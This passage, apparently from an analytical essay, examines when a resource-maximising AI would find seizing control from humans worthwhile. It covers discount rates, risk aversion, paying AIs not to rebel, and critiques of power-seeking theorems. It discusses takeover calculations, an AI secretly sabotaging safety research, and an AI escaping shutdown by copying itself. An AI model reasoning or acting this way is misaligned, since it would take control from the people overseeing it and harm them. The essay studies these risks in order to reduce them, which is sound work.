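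*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) warns that giving AIs short-term preferences, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make them safer, could backfire. The argument comes from the economics of dictatorship. A ruler who cares only about this year takes everything at once, but one who expects to collect taxes for many years benefits when the population prospers and so has a reason not to ruin it. On this account, an extremely powerful AI with a long horizon would treat people better than an impatient one, because hurting them would also hurt its long-run interests.

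Suppose that people's property yields 10% of its value each year, and that an AI could either take the yield every year or seize the property now. It would seize the property only if its discount rate were above 10%, so a more patient AI would take the yield. But this protection depends on people producing something the AI can't produce more cheaply itself. In Binder's fully automated economy, a patient AI would have less reason to keep people prosperous.

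Other proposals change how much the AI wants rather than its patience. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet disempower its developers, but wants high scores so much that its safety research becomes careless. Giving it the scores might let it do the research properly. Redwood Research, which studies ways to limit the danger from untrustworthy AI, would still prefer to avoid such unintended wants in the first place.

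If an AI's wants are cheap enough to satisfy completely, σ is close to 100%, and takeover can add only a sliver of value. Discounting then does restrain the agent. Suppose that it can get 99.9% of what it wants by cooperating, and that a takeover would interrupt its ordinary satisfactions for a month. At a 5% discount rate, a month's delay costs 0.4% of V, four times what the takeover could gain. An agent with no discount rate would lose almost nothing by the delay, and might go ahead if takeover were certain and free. (Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has really made one paperclip.)

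Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have bad goals, it would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a poor chance of winning a rebellion, so people could often pay it not to rebel.

If value is proportional to resources, an AI with a 40% chance of winning a war requires 40% of future resources to stay peaceful. If value grows as the square root of resources, 16% is enough, because the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. For an AI with a 10% chance of winning, the required share falls from 10% to 1%. The discount rate doesn't affect these shares as long as the AI receives them when it would have received the spoils of war.

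Paying early doesn't solve the problem for an AI that values outcomes in proportion to resources. If its discount rate is well below the growth rate, everything on Earth today is worth less to it than a tiny share of the solar system later. People would have to promise it something decades ahead, and it would have to believe them. If it thought the promise had only a 50% chance of being kept, it would need twice the share. The LessWrong post *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* discusses deals of this kind. For example, people might promise something to an AI that had secretly sabotaged safety research in return for identifying the sabotage. Such deals could reduce the risk of takeover and provide evidence about it.

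### Rules, rights and plans that fail

Many people would object to deciding this by calculation. Seizing control by force violates people's rights, and on many moral views a good enough outcome doesn't make that permissible, so someone could accept every number above and still oppose seizing control.

A maximiser doesn't hold such a view, though it might assign a penalty to breaking a rule and include that in C. But a finite penalty gives little protection when V is very large. In the fast-growth example, C/V was about one part in ten trillion. If the agent gave the harm it caused a million times more weight, C/V would still be only about one part in ten million. Saklakov represents an AI that never confronts people by making C effectively infinite, and under fast growth C would have to be close to that to prevent confrontation. Carlsmith also worries that a very capable AI might find a way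 to take over without breaking its rules as it understood them. That is harder if only a few routes to power exist, because people can then cover each of them.

A maximiser also has reasons to bind itself. If people can tell that it would attack whenever the sum favoured attacking, they will watch it closely or shut it down, and σ falls. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* makes the related point that rulers sometimes limit their own power so that their subjects will invest more. An agent that could make its restraint credible might therefore expect more from cooperation than one that remained free to attack. But this reason disappears if the agent becomes strong enough that nobody can threaten it.

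A more practical objection is that plans for seizing power usually look better to the planner than they are. In the condition, p is the probability that the agent both wins the struggle and keeps control until growth has produced the value it fought for. Suppose the agent in the fast-growth example has a 2% chance of losing power each year. Its chance of remaining in control for the 44 years before the economy reaches the ceiling is about 41%, so its 65% chance of winning becomes a 27% chance of success. With σ at 60%, it should cooperate.

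That objection is strong against a human group or an AI roughly as capable as its rivals, but weaker against an AI that far surpasses everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual reply, that a sufficiently superior AI would find disempowering humanity easy, so the downsides would be small and the benefits very large. Carlsmith agrees that the classic argument works best when an AI can take over very easily and in many ways. He thinks a single AI could plausibly gain such an advantage if progress were very fast, but he doubts this is inevitable, because other powerful AIs might be able to restrain it. When takeover is harder, p, σ and the consequences of failure all matter again.

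### Would real AIs be maximisers?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether the usual arguments show that AIs would seek power on a catastrophic scale. He separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

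The argument requires severe misalignment, since an AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. In one severe kind, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", an agent values some goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering people. This happens when C/V becomes tiny. An agent that maximises discounted welfare, values resources in proportion to their quantity and expects fast growth has this property even if it gives every human life its full weight. Thorstad's doubts therefore concern whether anyone would build such an agent, not the arithmetic that applies to it.

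He thinks the familiar examples give little reason to expect it. In one, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours. In another, simple game-playing systems learned to collect keys when they should have opened chests. When he put the cancer case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, it refused on moral grounds. He argues that systems trained on almost all areas of human knowledge are much less likely to misread their goals so badly. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system with real power would act, but it does count against the idea that capable systems must take instructions literally.

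Saklakov relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that in many simple decision problems, most possible reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that this theorem doesn't establish that AIs would seek catastrophic amounts of power, and his *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises related problems for an earlier theorem. Saklakov's model adds the assumption that the AI can escape shutdown only by permanently taking control from people, so a motive to avoid shutdown becomes a motive to take over. In practice, an AI might reduce the risk of shutdown by being useful, by negotiating, or by copying itself somewhere safe. Each of these raises σ, and some would harm people much less than others.

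A theorem about most reward functions is also weak evidence about the few that developers will actually train. Carlsmith makes the same point, although he is more worried than Thorstad. He says it is an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives well enough to avoid the dangerous ones. Choosing a discount rate is one way to shape those motives, but if the discount rate is below the growth rate, an agent for which value grows in proportion to resources will still find seizure worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds σ by a small margin.
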